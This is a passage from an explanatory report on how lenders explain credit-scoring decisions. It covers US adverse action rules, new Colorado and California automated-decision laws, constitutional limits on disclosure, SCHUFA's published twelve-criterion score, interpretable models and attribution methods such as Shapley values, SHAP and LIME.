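In 2026 the CFPB cut back other parts of Regulation B. The changes it proposed in November 2025 concerned disparate impact (a policy that harms one group more than others without intent to discriminate), discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes for underserved groups. In June 2026 the agency withdrew earlier advice on such programmes as outdated, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. In August, seven federal agencies rescinded a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to offer them, according to Volkova (2026), *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

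None of these changes removed the notice duty. The CFPB's published commentary still contained it in August 2026, including the passage about factors whose relevance is unclear. However, the changes make some notices less useful. An applicant who learns that a lender counts house moves might suspect that the practice disadvantages one ethnic group more than others, but can do much less with that suspicion if the regulator pursues only intentional discrimination.

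### What examiners can see

A single letter can't show whether an input stands in for race or another forbidden characteristic. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies, PYMNTS reported. An examiner who can run the model on thousands of applications can check for this, but an applicant who reads "rental history" in a notice can't.

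Federal bank regulators already have the necessary power. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, may examine "all the affairs of the bank", even without a complaint or suspected violation. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have similar powers over other banks. The CFPB supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets and some nonbank companies, including the large credit bureaus. An examiner could ask the invented lender for a working copy of its model, the 2,000 test loans and the minutes of the meeting that approved house moves.

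US law requires lenders to have some of that evidence if their scoring model uses an applicant's age. Regulation B requires such a model to be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", which means that the lender must build and regularly revalidate it using accepted statistical methods. The lender shows these evidential reasons to its examiner, not to the applicant.

Regulators have asked about opaque models for some time. In July 2023, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that supervisors would check whether banks had proper controls over new credit technology, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). Sexton (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* that by June 2026 the Federal Reserve and the OCC were asking banks hard questions about their use of AI. The OCC has since given its examiners a framework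 for reviewing AI.

Access is harder when an outside firm owns the model. Bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, including statistical work, but a firm that only sells finished scores might argue that this power doesn't cover its formula. The Federal Trade Commission has authority over many lenders that are not banks. It does not routinely examine them, but in an investigation it can issue a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents or answer questions. That power falls far short of the twice-yearly tests that Citron and Pasquale wanted.

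### Colorado

From 1 January 2027, two states will require companies to tell people more about automated decisions. Colorado's first law on the subject, passed in 2024, never took effect. After two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower act (National Law Review, *Colorado’s SB 26-189*, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when technology that processes personal data helps to decide about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. The output does not have to be decisive. It only has to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. If the decision goes against the person, the company has 30 days to send

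- "a plain language description" of the decision and of the role the technology played
- instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

The list does not include the reasons for the decision. The 2024 law would have required companies to disclose the "principal reason or reasons", but the new law dropped this requirement. Loan applicants lose little, because ECOA already entitles them to the principal reasons. But a rejected job applicant may learn that a named program ranked her using her employment history and a personality test, without learning which counted against her.

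The person who reviews the applicant's case gets more information than she does. The act says the reviewer must have enough to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output", though not the source code or the model's weights. The employer therefore needs to have these factors ready for its own staff and could easily send them to the applicant too, but the act does not require it to.

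The act also lets a company withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells the person that it is withholding something. Unlike in Europe, no authority has to weigh the competing interests first. The right to correct data does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so someone can correct a false record of a missed payment but can't demand a different score from the same facts. Only the attorney general can enforce the act.

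A lender can combine the Colorado notice with its ECOA letter, but an ordinary ECOA letter doesn't meet the state's requirements. The lender can meet them by adding a short statement that it used technology covered by the Colorado act and instructions for getting the rest of the required information. Lenders may also argue that FCRA overrides part of the act, because FCRA prevents states from adding to some of its notice duties.

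The legislature left many details to Colorado's Department of Law, which proposed rules in August 2026 and has now adopted them. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2 December 2026), the rules extend the act's financial category to loan servicing and debt collection, so a borrower could be entitled to a notice about an automated decision on a loan she already has. The rules also set out when a company may refuse human review, which the act requires only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

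### California

California's rules on automated decisions come closer to the European wording. From 1 January 2027, a person can ask a company for "information about the logic" of the technology it used to make a significant decision about them. Regulators approved the rules in September 2025 as part of the regulations under the state's consumer privacy act. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies have an extra year to comply with the part on automated decisions.

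Under the rules, this information must enable the person to understand how the technology processed their personal information to produce its output. It may include the output and the parameters behind it. The Court of Justice of the European Union also defined "logic" by what the person needs to understand. On this reading, the invented lender could not satisfy the request by describing its training method. It would probably have to tell the applicant that her missed payment and card balance mattered most, and perhaps how much each one lowered her score.

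Few loan applicants are likely to be able to use California's rules, because the state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law and much of the information in credit reports. These exemptions take most of an ordinary bank's scoring outside the rules, even though the rules list lending as a significant decision. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's act covers various data that California exempts, and expects Colorado's rules to have more influence on policy as a result.

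The California right is more useful to someone whom an employer rejected by algorithm, but it applies only if the technology replaced or substantially replaced human judgment. An employer avoids the rules if an employee knows how to interpret the score, considers it alongside other information and has the authority to decide differently. Companies may also omit trade secrets from what they disclose.

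### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits how much further states can go, because it restricts laws that make companies speak as well as laws that silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what a business offers, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter about laws that require companies to express opinions.

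In October 2025 a federal judge in New York applied *Zauderer* to a state law that requires shops to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data. A retailers' association argued that the law forced its members to give a misleading and ominous warning, but the judge dismissed the case because the required statement was factual. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to suspend a law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. The developer xAI had objected that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. The California ruling was preliminary, but both decisions suggest that states can require companies to disclose fairly plain facts about automated systems.

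Companies have had more success challenging laws that require them to evaluate themselves. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and deal with hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children and give the assessments to the state on request, even though the state would have kept them confidential.

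For scoring, the safest demands are therefore for facts about the calculation. Anyone with the model can check the statement "Your missed payment lowered your score." An order to explain why it is fair to count house moves requires the lender to give an opinion on a disputed question, and is easier to challenge. A regulator that wants the lender's justification would do better to request existing minutes and memos than to order the lender to write a new one.

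### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given test data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. Under the law in force from 1972 to 1978, the agency had promised to keep such data confidential if the company marked them as trade secrets. The Court held that publishing those data, or using them to assess a competitor's product, could be a taking because Monsanto had reasonably relied on the promise.

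Monsanto lost on the data it submitted after 1978. By then the law set out how the agency could use and disclose the data, and the company had chosen to submit them in return for permission to sell its pesticides. The Court also refused to stop the agency from using the older data, because Monsanto could claim compensation instead.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) makes it hard for a state to justify publishing a scoring formula just by giving enough warning. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and let the state publish the lists if this could benefit public health. The federal appeals court in Boston held that the law took the companies' trade secrets. It rejected the argument that they had agreed to this by continuing to sell cigarettes in the state, because Massachusetts had offered them nothing comparable to a pesticide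 registration in return.

A lender could make the same argument if a state made publication of the lender's formula a condition of lending there. The state would reply that lending often requires a licence already, and that the public has a strong interest in how lenders judge people. The ruling also binds courts only in and around New England, and the judges in the majority did not all agree on the reasoning. Still, a state that published formulas developed under a promise of secrecy would probably have to pay for them, and publishing future formulas would carry considerable risk.

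### Publication, notices and confidential examination

Notices to individuals are easier to defend, because lenders have sent them since the 1970s and no one now develops a scoring model expecting to keep every reason for a refusal secret. A notice that names two factors also reveals little of value to a competitor. But if the invented lender told every refused applicant the exact points for each item, a competitor could work out the formula from a handful of letters. That would be harder with a model of several hundred trees.

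Confidential examination is the legally safest option. The lender keeps its trade secret, so it has little basis for claiming that the government has taken it. Handing over a model and existing records also does not require the lender to express an opinion. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold both trade secrets and bank examination reports. A state that wants its own agency to examine scoring models should write similar protections into the statute. Otherwise, a competitor might obtain the formula through a public records request, and the lender could sue the state for the loss of its secret.

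## Scores whose whole calculation can be published

A company is free to publish its own scoring formula, though a US state that published lenders' formulas might have to compensate them. SCHUFA published its own on 17 March 2026, when it introduced a scorecard that people can add up themselves. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the new model uses twelve criteria, while the previous one used about 250 items of data. SCHUFA describes its new openness as voluntary, though some commentators think the European rulings on scoring left it little choice.

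### Twelve criteria and 999 points

The new score runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. The table applies the score's twelve criteria to an invented woman in her twenties who has had a bank account for four years, opened a second one this year and moved house three months ago. She has no loans and no credit card. The points for framework loans (credit lines that people draw on as needed), new instalment loans and remaining terms come from *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), which compiled them from SCHUFA's website. The other points come directly from SCHUFA's pages.

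| Criterion | Possible points | Her situation | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Four years | 23 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Three months | 0 |
| Age of newest framework loan | 0–36 | None | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, last 12 months | 0–117 | One | 82 |
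| Enquiries from outside banking, last 12 months | 0–99 | One | 99 |
| New instalment loans, last 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Credit status (how earlier instalment loans ended) | 0–19 | No loan | 9 |
| Property loan | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **702** |

The maximums add up to exactly 999 and the minimums to 100, so the published score has no room for a hidden thirteenth criterion.

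Suppose she now forgets a phone bill, ignores the reminders, and the phone company reports her. While the debt is open, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells companies only that she has an unpaid debt. Once she pays, she gets 100 points for this criterion instead of 264, and her score is 538. If nothing else changes, the criterion is worth 135 points after a year and 152 after two, which brings her score to 573 and then 590. SCHUFA deletes the record three years after payment, and her score rises by 112 points to 702.

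A settled default initially lowers everyone's score by the same 164 points, whatever else is on their record, unlike a missed payment in the invented lender's formula. SCHUFA says on its page about this criterion that an enquiry from a debt collector also lowers the score for twelve months, but doesn't say by how much.

She can also work out how a decision would affect her score before she makes it, something Citron and Pasquale wanted special software for. If she gets her first credit card, she loses the 24 points that SCHUFA gives people without one. She loses another 38 points if a bank makes a second enquiry within a year, unless it comes within 28 days of the first, because SCHUFA then counts the two as one. Together, these losses would lower her score from 702 to 640. Even after a year, the card would give her 23 points, one fewer than having no card.

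People can still misreport a published calculation. Huertas, writing for PwC Legal's financial clients, includes the customer's age and number of phone contracts among SCHUFA's twelve criteria, but neither is on SCHUFA's own list. A bank that copied his list into a refusal letter could give its customer a false reason, so the scorer's own document is a safer source for anyone answering a demand.

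### What people still asked

The German consumer advice centres soon received complaints. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) analyses case reports that the centres wrote between March and May. Advisers write such reports about especially striking cases, and vzbv warns that the reports don't show how common a problem is. They can show what people did not understand when they could see the points.

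SCHUFA's points for time at an address are clear: none for the first seven months, 63 after ten years and 94 after twenty. Someone who moves after twenty years therefore loses 94 points, more than half the number lost for a newly settled default. One person asked the advice centre in Hesse, "What does my home have to do with my finances?" SCHUFA says that, statistically, people who have lived somewhere only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties, but it gives no figures.

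This person had the calculation, the contributing factors and the means to work out any counterfactual. They had an evidential reason only as an assertion, without the number of people who had moved or the share who defaulted. They had no causal reason, and no argument that it is fair to penalize people for moving to a new job. The criterion may also be unlawful, because section 37a of the German data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026, bans scorers from using address data, which might include time at an address.

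SCHUFA gives a fuller explanation for property loans, which earn 55 points. It says borrowers with such loans default less often because banks check applicants in detail and usually lend only to people with stable finances. This is plausible, but it explains who gets a mortgage and gives no reason to think that taking one out makes anyone more reliable.

Other complaints concerned what the score leaves out. A man with more than 300,000 euros in accessible funds and no debts felt that his score of 695 had harmed him. None of the twelve criteria measures wealth, so his score could be correct by SCHUFA's rules and still be little help in judging whether he could pay a bill. He can at least see this from the published list of criteria, and he can show a bank his savings.

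Some people wanted to know why their rating had dropped when the new score replaced the old one. They cannot work this out from the new points, because explaining a change requires both formulas and SCHUFA has published only the new one. Huertas reports that, according to SCHUFA, 83 per cent of consumers stayed in the same class, 9 per cent moved up and 8 per cent moved down. If those shares hold for all 68 million people on file, more than five million moved down.

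Disclosure can expose an error without getting it fixed. In another case, a man found that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong age for his address. SCHUFA offered to correct the entry only if he supplied an official certificate of residence at his own expense, and it did not tell him where the wrong date had come from.

SCHUFA has answered some of the criticism. It responds to the complaint that the score penalises young people by saying that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are rated "good" or "excellent", according to Jäger, and that a score can improve quickly. To the complaint that the score penalises people for comparing offers, SCHUFA replies by pointing to the 28-day rule and saying it has cut the weight of enquiries from 40 per cent in its earlier score for banks to about 20 per cent. The table supports the 20 per cent figure, since the two enquiry criteria are worth at most 216 of the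 999 points. vzbv notes that SCHUFA also says it is working on the loss of points when people switch contracts.

The answer about enquiries is good, and people can check it. The answer about young people is weaker, because a third of them score below "good" and the answer does not show that this third defaults more often than older people with the same score. Neither answer gives the person in Hesse a reason for including the address in the calculation.

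### Picking the principal reasons

An American lender that uses a scorecard has to choose which of the factors that lost the applicant points to mention, because an adverse action notice gives only the principal reasons. The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B suggests two methods. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and pick the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. The first method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing minimum, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

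Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with three factors and refuses a woman who scored 100 points for payments, 39 for enquiries and 20 for account age.

| Factor | Her points | Average, barely passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 100 | 200 | 100 | 220 | 120 |
| Enquiries | 39 | 60 | 21 | 95 | 56 |
| Account age | 20 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 159 | 305 | 146 | 345 | 186 |

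Payments come first under both methods. Account age comes second and enquiries third under the first method, and the order of these two is reversed under the second. The people who barely passed tend to have many enquiries but old accounts, so she looks similar to them on enquiries and worse on account age. A lender that names two reasons could truthfully write "payments; account age" or "payments; enquiries".

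The choice matters to her because, if a fraudster had applied for cards in her name, "enquiries" would lead her to check her credit file, while "account age" would suggest that she can only wait. The commentary accepts either method, and any other that gives substantially similar results. It also lets the lender calculate the averages when developing the scorecard, so the averages may describe applicants from several years ago.

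The first method seems better for explaining a refusal. Its shortfalls add up to 146 points, the gap between her score and that of a typical person who barely qualified for the loan. The second explains why she ranks below a typical applicant, and applicants include people who passed easily and people the lender also refused. A lender that expects complaints could print both columns.

People who look up their SCHUFA points are likely to compare them with the maximum. The woman with 702 points is 94 points short of the maximum for her address, 57 short for credit cards and 55 short for property loans. Her address looks like her main weakness, although a young person who has lived in one place for twenty years has probably never left home. It would be more realistic to compare her points with the average for people whom lenders accept.

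Both of the CFPB's methods require each factor to have its own points. The invented lender's formula does not meet this requirement because it assigns 60 points to the combination of a missed payment and a high card balance.

### Rules and curves that people can read

The scorecard is the oldest kind of interpretable model, meaning a model that people can read directly. Computer scientists have developed other kinds that a program can learn from data.

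One kind of score that can be published in full is a short list of rules. The invented lender could replace its formula with a single rule that refuses anyone who has both a missed payment and a high card balance and accepts everyone else. This gives the same decision as the formula for all eight kinds of applicant. It also shows that a house move never changes the outcome at the current cut-off of 620, which is hard to see from the formula. But the rule cannot rank people, so it would be no use to a lender that charges riskier borrowers more.

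Learning a good short list is hard because even a small set of inputs allows an enormous number of possible lists. Researchers have written programs that search them systematically and trade accuracy against length. The best-known result, from a group that included the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, and on records from one Florida county it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret program that contributed to Eric Loomis's sentence. Being readable does not make the list fair, but it lets anyone see that one of the rules treats young men differently from young women, and object to it.

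Another kind is the additive model with learned curves. A scorecard assigns points in a few steps for each input, such as one, four or ten years with a bank. An additive model can instead learn a smooth or jagged curve for each input, and the score is still the sum of the values read off the curves. For the invented lender, the curve for card balances might take off 5 points at 30 per cent of the limit, 25 at 50 per cent and 45 at 90 per cent. This curve would remove the sudden drop between 49 and 51 per cent.

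Developers can also allow pairs of inputs to interact and print a small table for each pair. The model stays readable as long as there are only a few pairs. The invented lender's formula is a tiny model of this type, with three separate terms and one pair.

A readable curve can also help developers find problems in a model. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Those patients had died less often in the records because hospitals had given them more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to send low-risk patients home would have endangered patients with asthma. Doctors could see the problem in the model and remove the asthma term. Developers of an opaque model might have missed it, since the prediction was accurate for past patients.

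### Rudin's case for requiring them

Rudin made the best-known argument for interpretable models in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She first argues that any explanation simpler than the opaque model it is added to must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. If the explanation disagrees with the model for one applicant in ten, an applicant reading it cannot tell whether it is wrong for them.

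Rudin also argues that opaque models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data consist of well-defined inputs, as credit files do. For many problems, many different models predict almost equally well, and she argues that with so many, at least one is likely to be simple. She admits that finding it can take more computing and more knowledge of the subject than training an opaque model.

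She suggests that the law could forbid opaque models for serious decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would require companies that use an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. The ban's weakness is that a lender that wants to keep its model secret has little reason to look hard for an interpretable one. The milder version has the same weakness to a lesser extent, but a regulator with the test data can repeat the search. The reports would also provide accuracy figures that are now hard to find.

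### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

The evidence on credit data is mixed. In 2018 FICO, with Google and several universities, ran a contest in which teams had to train an opaque model on about 10,000 applications for home equity credit and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable additive model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones.

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found that a neural network, a model that passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, predicted default better than logistic regression. He compared the two, along with boosted trees, on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2 per cent of borrowers defaulted within a year. His measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a worse rating to a randomly chosen defaulter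 than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Logistic regression reached 0.734 and the neural network 0.792, so the neural network would put about 58 more of every 1,000 such pairs in the right order.

That difference is substantial for a lender. But logistic regression is one of the simplest interpretable models, and it normally gives each input a single weight. A model that used learned curves instead, and added a few well-chosen pairs of inputs, might close part of the gap. The result is therefore stronger evidence against replacing every model with plain logistic regression than against Rudin's position.

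A better ranking does not always lead to better decisions either. If the invented lender drops the combined term from its formula, people with both problems score 620 or 610 instead of 560 or 550. Everyone else keeps the same score, which is at least 650. With a cut-off of 630, the lender would refuse the same people as before. It would lose accuracy only if it also used the score to set interest rates, because it would then underestimate the risk of anyone with both problems.

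Alcarva also measured how the models treated a marginalised group defined by ethnicity and social position. He used the disparate-impact ratio, which compares how often two groups get a favourable result and equals 1 when they get it equally often. The ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network, though none of the models used sensitive characteristics as inputs. One correction method raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, which was still higher than plain logistic regression's. A regulator who cares most about equal treatment might therefore prefer a corrected opaque model to an uncorrected readable one. Publishing the logistic regression would not have revealed its ratio of 0.67, because nobody can calculate the ratio from the weights without knowing who applied.

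SCHUFA says that its new score still predicts well and that corporate customers have confirmed this in tests. Huertas repeats the claim but gives no figure. Comparing the AUC of the old and new scores on the same borrowers would show how much predictive power was lost in the change from 250 items to twelve criteria, and SCHUFA could publish both values without revealing anything about an individual.

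### Changing behaviour for points

Much of SCHUFA's new score is hard to game even without the secrecy that was supposed to prevent gaming. Of its 999 points, 508 depend on payment defaults and on how long someone has had a bank contract, a credit card and an address, so people can earn those points only by paying their debts or by waiting. The rest is easier to influence, and SCHUFA itself advises people to take out one large loan rather than several small ones, keep financial products for a long time, and do their comparison shopping within a short period.

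If people follow this advice without becoming better at repaying, a score of 702 will indicate a higher risk than it does now. SCHUFA can test for this by comparing the default rates of people with the same score in successive years.

The complaints suggest that consumers may be the first to suffer. Some told the advice centres that they felt forced to consider their score before switching provider. Someone with no recent bank enquiries loses 35 points for opening a free account to replace one that costs ten euros a month. If the old account was their only bank contract and twenty years old, they could lose up to 69 more once SCHUFA stops counting it. Staying would cost them 120 euros a year and would not make them any more likely to pay their bills. This is a fault in the choice of criteria, and keeping the points secret would only have kept people from noticing it.

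### Opaque scores beside the published one

A lender that finds a published score too crude can add its own model. Huertas advises financial firms to check whether the SCHUFA score's twelve criteria are enough for their purposes or whether they need more data or internal models. If a bank combines the score with a secret model and refuses the woman with 702 points, she can verify every point and still not know why the bank refused her.

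SCHUFA also sells more than the published score. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises September 2026 reports by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that SCHUFA uses further models, including a separate score for mortgages. *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request and that SCHUFA rejects the accusation that it is less transparent than it claims. Even if SCHUFA's description of the twelve-criteria score is accurate, it may be of little use to someone whose bank relied on the mortgage score.

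The old industry scores remain in use. About a quarter of the companies that used them had switched by March 2026, and SCHUFA expected half to have done so by the end of the year, according to Huertas and Jäger. Banks must notify their supervisor and get approval before switching, and SCHUFA will offer both generations of scores until the end of 2028. Until then, a refused applicant should ask the bank for the name and version of every score it used before adding up any points.

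## Dividing a score among its inputs

A bank that refuses an applicant based on a model with several hundred decision trees may still owe that person reasons, but it has no table of points in which to look them up. It can look for reasons with an attribution method, which divides the score among its inputs without anyone having to read the model itself. The method runs the model on altered versions of the applicant's data and compares the results.

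A score is hard to divide among its inputs when they interact, as they do in the invented lender's formula. The refused applicant scored 550, which is 150 points less than someone with no missed payment, no high card balance and no recent house move. The obvious way to divide the 150 points is to remove one problem at a time and count the points she regains. She would gain 100 points without the missed payment, 100 without the high balance and 10 without the house move, which add up to 210. This total is 60 too high because removing either the missed payment or the high balance also removes the 60-point penalty for having both, so the method counts that penalty twice. Adding one problem at a time to a clean record leaves the penalty out, because the losses of 40, 40 and 10 points add up to only 90.

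### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from a joint effort among the people who took part. Each person's share is the amount their arrival adds to the total when people join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

For a score, the inputs take the place of the people. The calculation starts from a baseline, here an applicant with none of the three problems, and changes the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values. It can change the three inputs in six different orders.

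| Order of switching | Missed payment | High balance | House move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, balance, move | −40 | −100 | −10 |
| Payment, move, balance | −40 | −100 | −10 |
| Move, payment, balance | −40 | −100 | −10 |
| Balance, payment, move | −100 | −40 | −10 |
| Balance, move, payment | −100 | −40 | −10 |
| Move, balance, payment | −100 | −40 | −10 |
| **Average** | **−70** | **−70** | **−10** |

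The whole 60-point penalty goes to whichever of the two main problems comes later. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each one's average share of the penalty is 30 points. The averages add up to exactly −150.

The general formula for the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in a group S, and the sum runs over every group S that does not include *i*. The score is v(S) when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. The last bracket is the change in the score when *i* switches to the applicant's value after the inputs in S have switched. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i* (3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). For the missed payment, the groups are the empty group, the balance alone,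 the move alone, and both together. Their fractions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the changes are −40, −100, −40 and −100. Multiplying each change by its fraction and adding the results gives −70 again.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that if an explanation has to give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

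- *Local accuracy.* The baseline score plus all the contributions equals the person's actual score.
- *Missingness.* An input that is missing from the person's data gets no points.
- *Consistency.* If the lender changes its model so that an input makes at least as much difference as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's contribution does not shrink.

Removing one input at a time violates local accuracy, because the deductions total 210 points, which would take the applicant from 700 to 490, and she scored 550. The conditions are sensible, but they don't prove that the missed payment lowered her score by 70 points, because nothing in the formula or the loan records makes it responsible for exactly half of the joint penalty. Splitting that penalty equally is a convention, and a fair one when there is no reason to favour either input.

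### How it became SHAP

Lundberg and Lee turned the Shapley value into the most widely known attribution method, SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations). Because most models cannot run with data missing, Lundberg and Lee had to decide how to handle the inputs outside S. They averaged over those inputs, so v(S) is the expected score for a person when only the inputs in S are known. The baseline is then the average score, and the contributions add up to the difference between it and the person's own score. Their earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), called these contributions "expectation Shapley" values.

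Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because each added input doubles the number of groups, from eight for three inputs to more than a billion for 30. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of groups or uses shortcuts designed for particular kinds of model, such as trees. The calculation takes much less work if the developer has limited how inputs can interact. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at the bank Wells Fargo that compares a refused applicant with a single accepted one. If inputs interact only in pairs, the method needs four calculations per pair, or 1,740 for a model with 30 inputs.

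### LIME

A rival method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. To explain one applicant's score, a program creates many variations on her data, runs the scoring model on each and counts those closest to her actual data most heavily. It then finds the weighted sum of the inputs that best matches the model's scores, usually with a penalty for using many inputs, and gives the weights in that sum as the explanation.

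The invented lender's applicant has only eight possible variations, including her real data. Suppose that each changed input cuts a variation's weight to a quarter. With no penalty for complexity, the best fit is

Score ≈ 738.4 − 88A − 88B − 10C

where A is the missed payment, B the high balance and C the house move. This gives the applicant 552.4, close to her real 550, but it gives someone with no problems 738.4 instead of 700. If all eight variations counted equally, the weights would be 70, 70 and 10, and the fitted sum would give her 565. The explanation therefore depends on what counts as "close", and the user has to decide that.

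Nair and colleagues consider LIME unsuitable for explaining refusals when the refused applicant and the accepted one are far apart, because a fit that is good near one may be poor near the other, as the example shows. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's users choose the weights by rule of thumb. They found the weights that make the same kind of fit produce Shapley values, and one version of SHAP uses them.

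### Compared with whom?

Shapley values depend just as much on a choice, because someone has to pick the baseline. Suppose that 10 per cent of the invented lender's applicants have missed a payment, 40 per cent have a high balance and 20 per cent have moved, and that the three occur independently. The average score is then 700 − 4 − 16 − 2 − 2.4 = 675.6.

Someone who learns that the applicant missed a payment, and knows nothing else about her, should lower their estimate of her score from 675.6 to 618, a drop of 57.6. Someone who already knows about her high balance should lower it from 648 to 558, a drop of 90. The average of the two drops is 73.8. For the high balance, the corresponding drops are 27.6 and 60, which average 43.8.

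Another possible baseline is people who barely passed. With a cut-off of 620, the lowest passing scores are 650 and 660, held by people with exactly one of the two main problems. Six in seven of them have a high balance, and one in seven has missed a payment.

| Baseline | Its score | Missed payment | High balance | House move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with no problems | 700 | −70 | −70 | −10 |
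| All applicants | 675.6 | −73.8 | −43.8 | −8 |
| Applicants who barely passed | 658 | −85.7 | −14.3 | −8 |

Every row is a correct calculation for the same applicant and model. The two main reasons tie only in the top row. In the bottom row, the card balance looks hardly more important than the house move, because most people who barely passed had a high balance too. Yet a lower balance would have raised her score by 100 points and got her the loan. If the model had more inputs, a list of four reasons could easily omit a contribution of 14 points.

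As with scorecards, the CFPB's commentary lets lenders use either of the last two baselines. According to Nair and colleagues, a common choice is a baseline with every input at or near its most favourable value. This baseline resembles the top row and explains why the applicant falls short of an ideal customer, as almost all applicants do. *Do not explain without context* (2021) shows the same effect on credit data by comparing one borrower with all customers, with those who repaid and with those who defaulted. A list of contributions is incomplete without its baseline, so anyone who demands the list should ask for the baseline too.

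### Inputs that go together

In the example, knowing about one problem didn't help predict the others. In real credit data, many inputs are correlated, and an attribution method can either preserve or ignore those correlations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting attributions, describes this choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods.

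Breaking the links means replacing each input without regard to the others, which can produce combinations that no real person could have. Suppose a lender records whether someone has ever been 30 days late and whether they have ever been 60 days late. Nobody can be 60 days late without first being 30 days late. The model gives 700 points to people who were never late, 660 to those who were only 30 days late and 600 to those who reached 60 days. It would also give a score to someone recorded as 60 days late but never 30, although it could not have learned from past borrowers what that score should be.

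The Shapley calculation uses this score anyway. If it is 700, an applicant with both marks loses 70 points for being 30 days late and 30 points for being 60 days late. If it is 500, she gains 30 points for being 30 days late and loses 130 for being 60 days late. Her explanation would therefore differ between two models that give every possible applicant the same score.

Keeping the links between inputs avoids impossible people but causes a different error, which *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) demonstrates with a model that uses only one of its two inputs. Suppose a lender deducts 100 points for a missed payment and ignores house moves. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, and 80 per cent of them have moved, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. An applicant who has missed a payment and moved scores 600, and the average across all applicants is 650.

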